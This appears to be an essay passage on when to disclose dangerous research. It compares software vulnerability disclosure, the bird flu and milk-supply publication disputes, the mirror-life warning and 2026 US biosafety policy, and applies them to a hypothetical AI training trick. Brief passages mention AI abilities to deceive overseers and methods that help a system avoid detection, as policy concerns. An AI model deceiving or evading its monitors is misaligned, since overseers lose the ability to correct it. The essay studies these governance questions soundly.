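In *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) used 14 honeypots to test whether publishing security flaws brings attacks. Honeypots are decoy computers with no legitimate users, so nearly anything that tries to break in is an attack. The researchers chose 328 flaws at random from a public database and counted attacks on each during nine periods of about a week between November 2002 and December 2003. They classed each flaw as secret, published without a patch, or patched, and estimated how attacks changed when its status changed.

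| Change in a flaw's status | Change in attacks per computer per day: before-and-after comparison | The same: regression |
|---|---|---|
| Someone publishes a secret flaw without a patch | +0.74 | +0.11 |
| The vendor patches a published flaw | −0.48 | +0.17 |
| The vendor patches a secret flaw, which also reveals it | +0.25 | +0.28 |

Both methods show more attacks after publication, though one estimate is nearly seven times the other. Their results conflict on whether patching a published flaw reduces attacks. A third model, which accounted for the passage of time, estimated that patching reduced attacks by about 31 a day. That figure is hard to believe because the average for each kind of flaw was below one attack a day. Only 44 of the 328 flaws were attacked at all.

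A patch can show attackers where the flaw is, because they can compare the old and new versions of the program. On average, the first attack came 16 days after publication when a patch was released at the same time, and 40 days when there was no patch. This is one reason Project Zero publishes the details 30 days after a fix. By then, skilled attackers have often worked them out, while most defenders don't have the resources for the same analysis.

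Secrecy did not always prevent attacks either. In about a quarter of the cases in which the honeypots recorded attacks (37 of 153), nobody had yet published the flaw. But Arora and colleagues took their sample from a database of flaws that eventually became public, so it leaves out flaws that stay secret for good, which may be the ones attackers never find.

*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, a 2015 study, compared full disclosure of security flaws with limited disclosure. Full disclosure made attacks start earlier and reach more targets, but did not change the total number of attacks. The effect was greater when many flaws came out at once, perhaps because attackers prefer times when defenders are busy. Earlier attacks can do more damage even if their number stays the same, because fewer users have installed a patch.

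Releasing working attack code seems riskier than releasing a description of the flaw. The security firms Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute analysed 473 flaws that attackers had used. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* reports their finding that releasing attack code before a patch gave criminals a head start without making companies fix the problem more urgently. Kenna sells security products, so an independent study would be more convincing.

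Project Zero argues that publishing a few unpatched flaws hardly helps attackers. Its reports usually describe one part of an attack that needs several, and anyone skilled enough to build the rest could normally have used a different flaw. That seems reasonable for software, where attackers have many flaws to choose from. The argument would not apply to porby's trick unless other developers had equally good tricks available.

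### When AI systems find the flaws

Waiting 90 days to disclose a flaw rests on the assumption that attackers probably won't find it in the meantime. Tom's Hardware's *Standard 90-day vulnerability disclosure policy is likely dead thanks to AI* describes claims that this assumption no longer holds because, once one person reports a flaw, others using AI tools may report it within days. Anand, a security expert, said he used such tools to build an attack on an already patched flaw in 30 minutes. He concluded that the 90-day window protects nobody.

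Contributors to the mailing-list thread *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026) disagreed about how serious the problem was. Jeremy Stanley worried about the growing number of reports and about details getting out early. Another contributor had sent about a dozen reports to a major project without being told that any was a duplicate, and thought duplicates would in any case help show which flaws to fix first. Neither a dozen reports to one project nor a few striking anecdotes on the other side can establish how common duplicates are.

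The right disclosure deadline depends heavily on how likely an attacker is to find the flaw independently. If that chance is 0.1% per day, it is about 9% over 90 days. If AI tools raise the daily chance to 2%, the 90-day chance rises to 84%, and even a seven-day deadline leaves a 13% chance. A shorter deadline also helps little if the vendor needs 42 days to write a patch. An article quoted in Schneier on Security's *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026) therefore calls for governments, vendors and emergency teams to coordinate large-scale patching, and for investment in automated repair.

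Defenders can also use AI to look for flaws. Google's Big Sleep does this, and it adopted the early-announcement trial alongside Project Zero. The flaws it finds are useful to defenders first because it reports each one privately to the vendor. This works only while vendors can keep up with the reports.

### Why AI research is harder to patch

During the dispute over GPT-2, AI researchers on both sides borrowed ideas from computer security. OpenAI called its release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", the security term for telling a vendor about a flaw before telling the public. Aaron Gokaslan, who helped copy the model, objected that software researchers often wait only about a month before going public. A University of Washington team made similar arguments for publishing Grover, a model that wrote fake news so that others could learn to detect it.

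Shevlane and Dafoe thought these arguments relied on facts about software that may not be true of AI. To judge whether disclosure helps attackers or defenders more, they also considered whether defenders would learn something new from publication and how many people would then look for a solution.

Software passes most parts of this test. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding a flaw on their own, so keeping it secret protects users less. But some computing flaws are much harder to repair. Project Zero extended its disclosure deadline to 216 days for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in processor chips.

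Outside software, a remedy may not exist. In 2003, a researcher with a background in computer security published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary one. The only complete remedy was to replace the whole lock system, and locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible. Shevlane and Dafoe also consider what would have happened if research on uranium enrichment had been published in the 1960s. It would have helped countries such as India and Pakistan destroy each other's cities, but it would not have helped anyone build better bunkers.

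They expected AI to be closer to these cases than to software, because many misuses of AI exploit ordinary social habits. Criminals had used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. This exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which is too useful to give up. Software that detects fake speech might help, but someone would have to monitor calls and deal with false alarms. A detector can also help attackers. The Grover team found that fake articles that had got past its detector were harder to catch afterwards, unless the detector trained on many of them.

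Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing computer security research would. They had no measurements of how often this happens, and they wrote in 2020, before AI tools began to change software security too. Their list of factors is more useful than their overall conclusion, because applying it to different research results can lead to different answers.

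| Factor | Typical software flaw | porby's training trick |
|---|---|---|
| Would others find it alone? | Often, and perhaps sooner with AI tools | Unknown; large AI companies are the likeliest to |
| Can readers apply it? | Usually only after more work | Yes, on a home workstation |
| Does it tell defenders something new? | Yes, it shows the vendor what to repair | Partly; safety researchers gain a method but no protection against faster AI progress |
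| Is there a remedy? | Usually a patch within weeks | No known one |
| Can a remedy spread quickly? | Often, through automatic updates | Every developer would have to hold back, or improve its safety measures in time |

Every factor except perhaps the first weighs against publishing the trick. Even if large companies already have it, publication would give it to everyone else, which is why Shevlane and Dafoe warned against looking only at the most capable actors.

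The trick also makes it harder to distinguish attackers from defenders, because a company could use it to make a model more harmless and more powerful in the same training run. For harms that nobody intends, Shevlane and Dafoe suggested delaying publication until researchers have repaired the technology itself. Here, the closest thing to a patch would be a version of the trick that keeps the safety gain without the faster learning. The researcher could look for one without telling anyone, but the search will fail if the safety gain comes from the faster learning.

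### Telling companies and governments first

Some AI results are much more like software flaws than porby's trick is. If someone finds that one company's chatbot gives out private information, the company can change the system on its own servers, so a private report with a deadline makes sense. Such a report makes less sense when the weakness comes from how all such models work, because no single company can remove it and the finder may need to warn many companies at once.

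A deadline starts only when someone reports a flaw, so outside researchers also need to be able to report safely. They may have broken a company's terms of use by testing its model, and could lose their accounts or face legal threats. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) discusses protecting these researchers. Computer security had a similar problem, and many software companies now publish policies on how to report flaws.

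In *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024) proposed extending the software model to dangerous abilities of AI systems, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and deceiving the people in charge of the system. A company or outside researcher who discovered such an ability would report it to a coordinator, preferably inside the US government. The coordinator would pass serious reports to "defenders", mainly groups of government agencies responsible for particular risks, and try to give them as much time as possible before the public found out.

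O'Brien and colleagues thought defenders could still do something useful without a patch. Governments could protect vulnerable services, AI companies could limit the immediate risk, and firms that rent out computing power could tighten security and keep records. In one of their two hypothetical cases, a company discovers before release that its model is good at cyberattacks and works with the government to use it to protect critical infrastructure. In the other, an improvement to a free biological design tool makes it better at designing pathogens, and officials gradually develop countermeasures. The cyber case is more promising because the same ability can find flaws for defenders to repair. The biological tool is already openly available, so early warning has to help before somebody uses it to design a pathogen.

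The proposal has practical difficulties. Many of the experts whom O'Brien and colleagues interviewed thought existing definitions of dangerous abilities were too vague. Companies unsure of the rules might report everything and overwhelm the coordinator, or report too little because they feared losing legal protection. The American reporting requirement came from a 2023 executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. O'Brien and colleagues had also asked Congress to appoint the coordinator, and a new law could replace the authority lost with the order.

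porby's trick would not fit neatly into this scheme, which covers what a model can do, not how someone trained it. But officials might have a use for the warning. O’Brien and colleagues noted that governments were deciding which AI systems to regulate partly by how much computing power went into training them. A trick that lets a home-trained model beat a commercial one would make such a threshold less reliable, and officials could start revising it before the trick became public. They wouldn't need the code to do this, only good evidence that training had become much cheaper. The researcher would still have to trust them not to pass that evidence to a company, or to a part of the government that wanted more powerful AI for itself.

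## What biology's review boards and public warnings show

Biologists have taken alarming results to officials, editors and each other for decades, and some of the reviews left a public record. In 2005, a scientific journal and health officials argued over a paper on the milk supply. In 2011 and 2012, a US government board reviewed two papers on bird flu. More recently, scientists from many fields privately investigated a form of artificial life that nobody has yet made, and then warned the public about it.

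### Two papers on bird flu

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) advises the US government on research that people could misuse. In autumn 2011, it reviewed two unpublished papers, one by Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands and one by Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin. Each described altered bird flu viruses that could pass through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. Until then, nobody knew whether this virus could adapt to spread between mammals. The finding was an important warning for health officials, but the details might also help someone start an outbreak.

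The board first recommended that the journals publish both papers with some details removed. A few months later, it reversed its advice. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) reports that members unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full. They also voted 12 to 6 in favor of publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper, once he had clarified several points.

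The board had learned a lot in between. At a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012, participants discussed unpublished data and the two scientists explained their results. Both then revised their papers. In late March, the board met behind closed doors for two days. Members questioned the scientists, talked to flu specialists, public health officials, journal editors and security experts from several countries, and received a classified briefing. According to NIH (2012), the US health research agency that had funded the work, the board considered the clearer manuscripts, new data from the field and further views from influenza biologists.

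Some of the new information was just a better explanation of the old results. CIDRAP's *Major players weigh implications of NSABB H5N1 reversal* reports that Fouchier's revised paper made clear that the airborne viruses had not killed the ferrets. His journal had also given him more space to discuss the benefits for public health. Kawaoka thought that explaining those benefits had played a key role in the board's discussions. If so, the original advice depended partly on what two short manuscripts had left out. A reviewer who reads two pages from porby's researcher could easily make the same mistake, and talking to the researcher before giving an opinion would be a simple way to avoid it.

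The board published the reasons of both sides, which is more useful than the vote alone.

| Question about Fouchier's paper | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Could someone soon misuse it? | Not as written, because the viruses did not appear to be both airborne and highly dangerous | Yes, because the altered viruses appeared to be airborne and about as dangerous as the original |
| Would it help health officials? | It might improve surveillance and decisions about vaccines | Probably not soon, and it might distract them from more important changes in nature |
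| What about international cooperation? | Withholding the details could damage it | Cooperation is essential, but the full benefits were unlikely to come soon |

In the first row, the two groups disagreed about a fact, namely what the viruses could do, even though both had read the same paper and heard the same presentations. Anyone trying to settle the dispute would know from the written reasons to start with that question. The second row is partly a forecast of how well health agencies would use the information, which virologists have no special advantage in predicting.

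How much confidence a 12 to 6 vote deserves depends on how independently the members judged. If publishing and withholding were equally likely to be right beforehand, and each member independently had a 60% chance of choosing correctly, the odds in favour of the majority would be (0.6/0.4)⁶, or about 11 to 1. A unanimous vote by six people would be equally strong evidence, because only the margin counts. If the 18 members instead formed three groups of six, and each group shared one judgement, the vote would amount to 2 to 1 and the odds would fall to 1.5 to 1. The board spent two days in discussion before it voted, so its members' judgements were not independent.

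NSABB's standard strongly favoured publication. The board supported unrestricted communication unless someone could directly misuse the information to create a significant, near-term risk, or the risks were so great that no benefit could justify them. Porby's trick would probably not meet the first condition, because a developer who used it to build a better product would not be misusing it in the usual sense, and the danger from faster AI progress might be years away. It could meet the second condition, but only if the reviewers already believed that such progress could be catastrophic.

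The board's majority and minority agreed that the government urgently needed a way to share sensitive findings only with people who had a legitimate need for them. The board's original plan to remove details would have worked much better with such a system, because health officials in countries with bird flu could have received the missing parts. The board said the obstacles were complex and often legal. Without such a system, reviewers who want to withhold details from criminals must also withhold them from public health laboratories, which makes full publication look better.

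The board also wanted someone to catch such problems before scientists did the experiments. The government released a policy on early review of dual-use research around the time of the March meeting. The National Academies' *Appendix B* (2013) dates the policy to 29 March, the day the meeting began. The journals published the two papers later that year. It is still unclear which side was right, because nobody can know what would have happened if the journals had removed the details.

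### The paper on the milk supply

Seven years earlier, Lawrence Wein of Stanford University and his co-author Liu modelled the illness and economic losses that would follow if a terrorist poisoned part of the American milk supply. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* accepted their paper. *Bioterror paper gets online* (Check, 2005) reported that the journal planned to publish it on 25 May but delayed it after the US health department objected.

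Officials had already had a chance to object, because Stuart Nightingale, who worked on emergency preparedness at the department, had asked to see the paper. Wein told CBS News that he sent it, heard nothing back and assumed there was no problem. Then Stewart Simonson, an assistant secretary at the department, wrote to the Academy's president, Bruce Alberts. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, Simonson called the research a "roadmap for terrorists" and urged the Academy not to publish it. This shows why a researcher shouldn't treat silence as approval, even when a reviewer has asked for the work.

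The Academy then learned in private discussions with government officials that the dairy industry had improved an important safeguard since the terrorist attacks of 2001, so the country might be safer than the paper estimated. Wein and Liu had not known about the improvement, but people in government and industry had. Open review would have revealed it only if one of those people had been willing to disclose it publicly.

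The journal published the paper about five weeks late, without substantive changes. In an accompanying editorial, *Modeling attacks on the food supply*, Alberts (2005) discussed the decision and the questions it raised about what belongs in the open scientific literature. Wein thought the journal had acted professionally and had been right to delay publication while it listened to the government. The delay did little harm and produced a relevant fact.

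Publication made a different kind of criticism possible. Wein had also written an opinion article for a general audience, claiming that a single terrorist could carry out such an attack by following instructions available online. In a reply on the website of the Federation of American Scientists, critics called the article inflammatory and said he misunderstood what terrorists could do. Even a careful model of the damage from a successful attack can reveal little about how likely anyone is to succeed. Specialists in terrorism were better placed to see that weakness than reviewers who mainly checked the model.

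The private discussions improved the estimate of how well the milk supply was protected, and the public argument questioned the assumptions about the attackers. Neither fully replaced the other. A better-chosen private panel could have included a terrorism specialist, but someone would still have had to realise that more than the mathematics needed checking.

The paper also offered a practical remedy, which porby's trick lacks. Wein and Liu recommended processing milk better, making voluntary federal guidelines compulsory, and testing all milk before delivery. The government and dairies could have made these changes before publication if officials had replied when they first saw the paper. In this respect, the problem was more like a software flaw than most dangerous research is, and a private report with a deadline might have suited it better than a late objection from a senior official.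 By the time the department protested, journalists had copies of the paper, and their reports of the protest gave it more publicity.

### Mirror life

Many molecules in living things are either left- or right-handed, like gloves. Mirror bacteria, which nobody has made, would be artificial bacteria built from the opposite versions of those molecules. In February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest ambitious projects for the US National Science Foundation, and making mirror bacteria was one of their favourites. They hoped it would teach them how cells work and lead to new medicines. Ornes (2026) reports in *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* that the foundation then paid for early work, and that funders in China and Germany supported related research.

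By 2024, many of those involved thought nobody should ever make a mirror bacterium. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, so a mirror bacterium might infect people, animals and plants without triggering much of an immune response. The predators that limit the numbers of ordinary bacteria might not recognise it either.

Chemists at Purdue University had raised this worry in 1992, when they briefly noted in response to a new discovery that mirror organisms might be immune to attack by ordinary life. A magazine article described a similar danger in 2010. Both warnings were public for years, but almost nobody examined them. John Glass, a synthetic biologist who attended the 2019 meeting, recalled that no immunologist or infectious disease specialist was there. Chemists didn't know how close biologists were to building artificial cells, and biologists didn't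 know how large a mirror molecule chemists could make. No one had the job of putting the relevant facts together, even though they were public.

### How the group found its missing experts

In 2019, the funder Open Philanthropy began paying Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to study biological risks, including mirror life. He grew more worried as he read, but he wasn't an expert in all the fields involved. In February 2022, he described his concerns over dinner to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, hoping Relman would tell him what he had missed.

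Relman couldn't find a mistake in the argument that mirror life would be catastrophic, so he asked ecologists, immunologists and other microbiologists he knew well, hoping that one of them would. None did, and each found something in the argument that was new to them. Relman then worked with the chemist Jack Szostak and others to look for a good counterargument. From late 2023, they asked experts to refute a specific hypothesis, that mirror cells would threaten humanity's existence if anyone built them.

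Asking experts to refute a claim is better than asking whether they are worried, because a specialist can look for flaws in the part of the argument they know without judging the rest. Timothy Hand, an immunologist at the University of Pittsburgh, was not worried at first, because the immune system can make antibodies against almost any shape. When he looked more closely, he realised that several steps before antibody production might fail. His first answer was correct but incomplete, and a synthetic biologist might have accepted it.

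Szostak and Glass led a formal working group that began in mid-2024. James Smith, who helped to run it, told 80,000 Hours that members met by video call and argued over the text in a shared document. Getting 38 people to agree on the exact wording was difficult. Two of the 38 wrote in Think Global Health that the group included experts on immunology, medicine, plant disease, ecology, evolution, biosecurity and planetary science as well as synthetic biology. The experts worked in countries including China, India, Brazil and the United States.

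Several members had good reason to want the opposite conclusion. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, had shared the 2019 grant for work towards mirror life. Glass feared that his research over the past 20 years could contribute to a catastrophe. This makes their judgement more convincing than that of the flu researchers Armstrong criticised, who tended to rely on reviewers with priorities like their own.

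Vaughn Cooper, another member, told the University of Pittsburgh that none of them had found a critical flaw in the argument. This is reassuring, but less so than 38 separate endorsements would be, because members had discussed the argument with one another for months and an expert who remained unconvinced would have been unlikely to sign the paper. Open Philanthropy also helped support the first inquiry and the report. Review by experts who had no part in writing the report would be a better test, and the US National Academies later began an independent study.

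The group took a risk by consulting so many people. If each person has a 99% chance of keeping a secret, as Conjecture assumes, the chance that all 38 authors would keep it is about 68%, and other people knew too. But a leak would have done limited damage, because the basic worry was already in print and nobody was close to making mirror bacteria. Consulting that many people would be far too risky for a method that works today.

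### Why the group went public

The working group published its warning in December 2024 in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, an article in *Science* (Adamala, Agashe, Belkaid and colleagues, 2024), accompanied by a 299-page technical report. The forum post *Technical report on mirror bacteria feasibility and risks* reproduces the report's explanation of why the group released it. The group accepted that publication would draw attention to a destructive possibility, and said that drawing attention to a threat is not always the best way to deal with it. It gave two reasons for publishing in this case.

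One reason for warning the public about mirror bacteria was that well-meaning scientists would probably have created them if nobody had objected. Some had wanted to for years, and funders were supporting the early steps. Scientists unaware of the danger might even have made the organism hardier so that it was easier to work with in the lab. Private warnings could have reached the leading laboratories, but not every student or funder who might take up the project later.

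The other reason was that people with bad intentions could do little with the information. The group estimated that success within a decade would take an effort like the Human Genome Project, with many skilled scientists, a large budget and free access to specialised supplies. Malicious people would therefore need help from others who didn't understand the danger, and publication would make that help harder to get. The group also thought that scientists could keep the technical barriers high by choosing not to develop a few critical components.

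In the second half of 2024, before the paper came out, Relman briefed the White House and the National Security Agency. Other authors met American research funders, the United Nations and the governments of Britain and Singapore, and reached the Chinese government indirectly. Glass said they were trying not to surprise anybody. This was a kind of coordinated disclosure. Officials had no patch to prepare, but they had time to check the argument and decide how to respond.

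porby's researcher could not copy this reasoning. Mirror life's likeliest creators were scientists who would stop once they understood the danger, whereas companies that learned of a cheaper way to train AI would probably start using it. The trick already works on a home workstation. Smith also saw few benefits that only a mirror organism could provide, so abandoning the goal cost little. And the authors could explain why the goal was dangerous without giving a method for reaching it, because no method existed.

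The case for publicity is stronger for some other AI results. Suppose many laboratories are working towards a design that one researcher has reason to think nobody could control. If the design is still years away and very expensive to build, a public warning could persuade well-meaning developers to stop and would give others little practical help. The researcher should still ask people from several fields to look for flaws in the argument before issuing a warning, since a mistaken public alarm would make people less likely to believe the next one.

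### What followed the warning

In February 2025, after a meeting at Asilomar in California, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless future research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. The Think Global Health article said that, as far as its authors knew, all research aimed at making mirror bacteria had stopped. A UNESCO committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium, and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, a science funder, said it would not pay for work leading to a mirror microbe.

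Governments responded more slowly. *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (Parker, Crawford and colleagues, July 2026) reported that governments had not yet set out policy responses. Three days before that paper appeared, the United States released a funding policy that covers mirror organisms in a footnote. Specialists met at the National University of Singapore in September to discuss the subject again, according to KZ24's Russian-language article *Опасность зеркальной жизни*.

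RAND, an American research organisation, also published a strategy for preventing anyone from creating mirror life. Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* summarises the strategy's argument that secrecy is not feasible, because the materials and skills are spread around the world, and is destabilising, because rival countries may suspect each other of secret work. That is a good argument for openness about intentions, but not necessarily for equal openness about methods. The strategy also calls for monitoring and ways to deter people from trying to create mirror life.

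Some scientists still think the warning was exaggerated or too early. Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, said in Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that mirror bacteria would compete badly and were unlikely to survive well. He later ranked the danger about 382nd on his list of threats to humanity, although he wanted research and discussion to continue. Ting Zhu, who makes mirror molecules at Westlake University in China, considered mirror organisms far beyond present science and opposed a broad moratorium on early research that might lead to medicines.

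Publication brought these objections into the open but hasn't settled them. The most direct test would be to make a mirror bacterium, which is what the warning is meant to prevent. Sceptics have suggested experiments on how the immune system responds to individual mirror molecules, which can't reproduce. These experiments could reduce the uncertainty, but they wouldn't show how a whole bacterium would behave outdoors.

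Even people who accept the danger disagree about where research should stop. Adamala would stop short of making mirror ribosomes, the part of a cell that makes proteins, because the remaining steps would then be fairly straightforward. Zhu wants to develop them because they could make useful drugs more efficiently. It was much easier for the authors to agree that nobody should build the final organism than to agree on a rule for the work that comes before it. AI researchers would probably find the same. Many people could agree not to build an uncontrollable system but disagree about whether to publish a training method that might contribute to one.

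The public warning had the unexpected benefit of giving people an example they could discuss in detail. A commenter on the forum post welcomed this, because they thought biosecurity had been so secretive that outsiders couldn't judge how serious its worst dangers were. Someone replied that experiments on dangerous viruses had already provided examples. Still, a field that keeps nearly everything private may gain from choosing one relatively safe case and explaining it fully.

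### What reviewers did not know at first

In all three cases, someone outside the original discussion had important information.

| | Bird flu | Milk supply | Mirror life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviewed it | A government advisory board, with outside experts | The National Academy of Sciences and government officials | Scientists whom a small group recruited from many fields |
| What they learned | Clearer results, field data and security information | An industry safeguard had improved | Immune defences might fail at several steps |
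| Time from first concern to decision | About half a year | About five weeks | Nearly three years after Esvelt told Relman |
| What the review changed | The board dropped its request to remove details | Nothing substantial in the paper | Some scientists gave up a long-term goal |
| What publication added | No clear test of who was right | Criticism of assumptions about terrorists | Wider agreement, open dissent and new funding rules |

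Better information made the bird flu board less worried about publishing and suggested that the milk supply was safer than the model implied, but it made the scientists studying mirror life much more worried. So consulting more kinds of expert doesn't reliably lead to more secrecy or more openness, which gives people on both sides of that argument a good reason to support it.

Three famous cases can't show how often review works, because results that reviewers kept secret would leave little public record, and so would false alarms that a colleague quickly dismissed. The record is better evidence of how particular reviews went wrong than of how many dangerous results they stopped.

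### American rules since 2025

The US government has moved from advising on individual papers to refusing to fund some kinds of research. In May 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to suspend or review projects that might involve "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which gives a biological agent harmful new properties. The policy that followed is dated 20 July 2026, and the NIH announced it eight days later. It replaced a 2024 policy and earlier rules on dual-use research, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026).

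The new policy can apply to any biological agent, whereas the older rules relied mainly on lists of specified pathogens. It covers research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of several listed outcomes, such as greater transmissibility, and that could also significantly harm society. Institutions that receive federal money for the life sciences must assess all their proposed and current work in those fields against these criteria.

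If a project clearly meets the definition, the government will not fund it. If it might meet the definition, the institution has to analyse the risks and benefits and plan how to reduce the risks. The project then goes to a government-wide independent body, whereas funding agencies used to review their own projects. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding and become ineligible for up to five years. Agencies have 120 days to explain how they will apply the policy. If that period began on the policy's date, it ends in mid-November 2026.

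Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who has long criticised risky experiments, welcomed the change. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026), he wrote that no number of lists could cover everything that biology might produce. He reads the policy as now prohibiting experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. In 2012, the board was divided over whether results that already existed should be published. A funding ban is meant to prevent such results from being produced, as Casper and Nanda advised AI researchers to do when choosing projects.

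Other scientists thought the wording was too vague. The Chinese article *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (虎嗅网, 2026) quotes Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter oversight, as saying that the policy could turn out too permissive or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, thought it was meant to discourage all research into infectious disease. The 40 projects that agencies suspended in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, remain suspended. Critics pointed out that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, so some of the suspended work may have posed little of the danger the policy is meant to address.

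A list of pathogens is easy to apply but misses anything new, including mirror life. A definition based on outcomes can cover new dangers, but scientists have to predict the outcome before starting, and reasonable people may disagree. The word "achieves" in the policy at least covers unexpected results, so a scientist who gets a dangerous result by accident can't use the lack of intent to justify continuing.

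Wain-Hobson reported that purely computational work is generally acceptable under the policy unless it involves a foreign organisation or person of concern. The policy does apply if the work leads to a biological agent that meets the definition. The White House will also set up a group of agencies to monitor developments that combine biology and AI. For now, the strongest controls apply when someone makes an agent in a laboratory, which may be long after a computer produced the dangerous idea.

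### What AI researchers could copy

The most useful practice to copy is how the mirror life group looked for missing expertise. The group started with a specific claim, asked which fields could refute it, and added people until someone had examined each part. A panel on porby's trick could do this with far fewer people. It should include people who can judge the engineering and the safety gain, as well as someone from outside alignment research who tries to argue that the whole worry is mistaken.

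Giving written reasons would also work well in AI review. A private AI panel could write a page for each side, as NSABB did, and give both to the researcher. If the majority thought the trick would not work on the largest models and the minority thought it would, the researcher would know which question mattered most, which a bare recommendation to publish would not show. The panel could keep the pages private until the result was public, then release them so that others could learn how it reached its judgment.

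Biology's power to enforce decisions would be much harder to copy. The NIH had funded the bird flu research, and an American university that ignores the 2026 policy could lose federal money for years. Biologists also depend on laboratories, trained staff and specialised supplies. Even so, the policy's reach is limited. The Chinese article reports that the government wants new legislation, which Congress would have to approve, to manage the risks of privately funded research. porby's researcher has no grant to lose and needs only a workstation. A company that pays for its own AI research can ignore a public funder's conditions unless it also wants that funder's money. A private panel would have to rely on persuasion, promises made in advance, or an employer's rules.

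Lists of dangerous agents would not transfer either, because an AI panel has no equivalent of a named virus to look for. Biology's own regulators no longer rely mainly on such lists. An AI panel could borrow their newer approach and list worrying outcomes, such as a large fall in the cost of training or a method that helps a system avoid detection. This list would reveal less than Kosoy's list of missing ingredients, because it would name the outcomes without suggesting how to achieve them. porby's trick would meet the first criterion as soon as the small model beat the commercial one, and the researcher would know to ask for help before running the next experiment.
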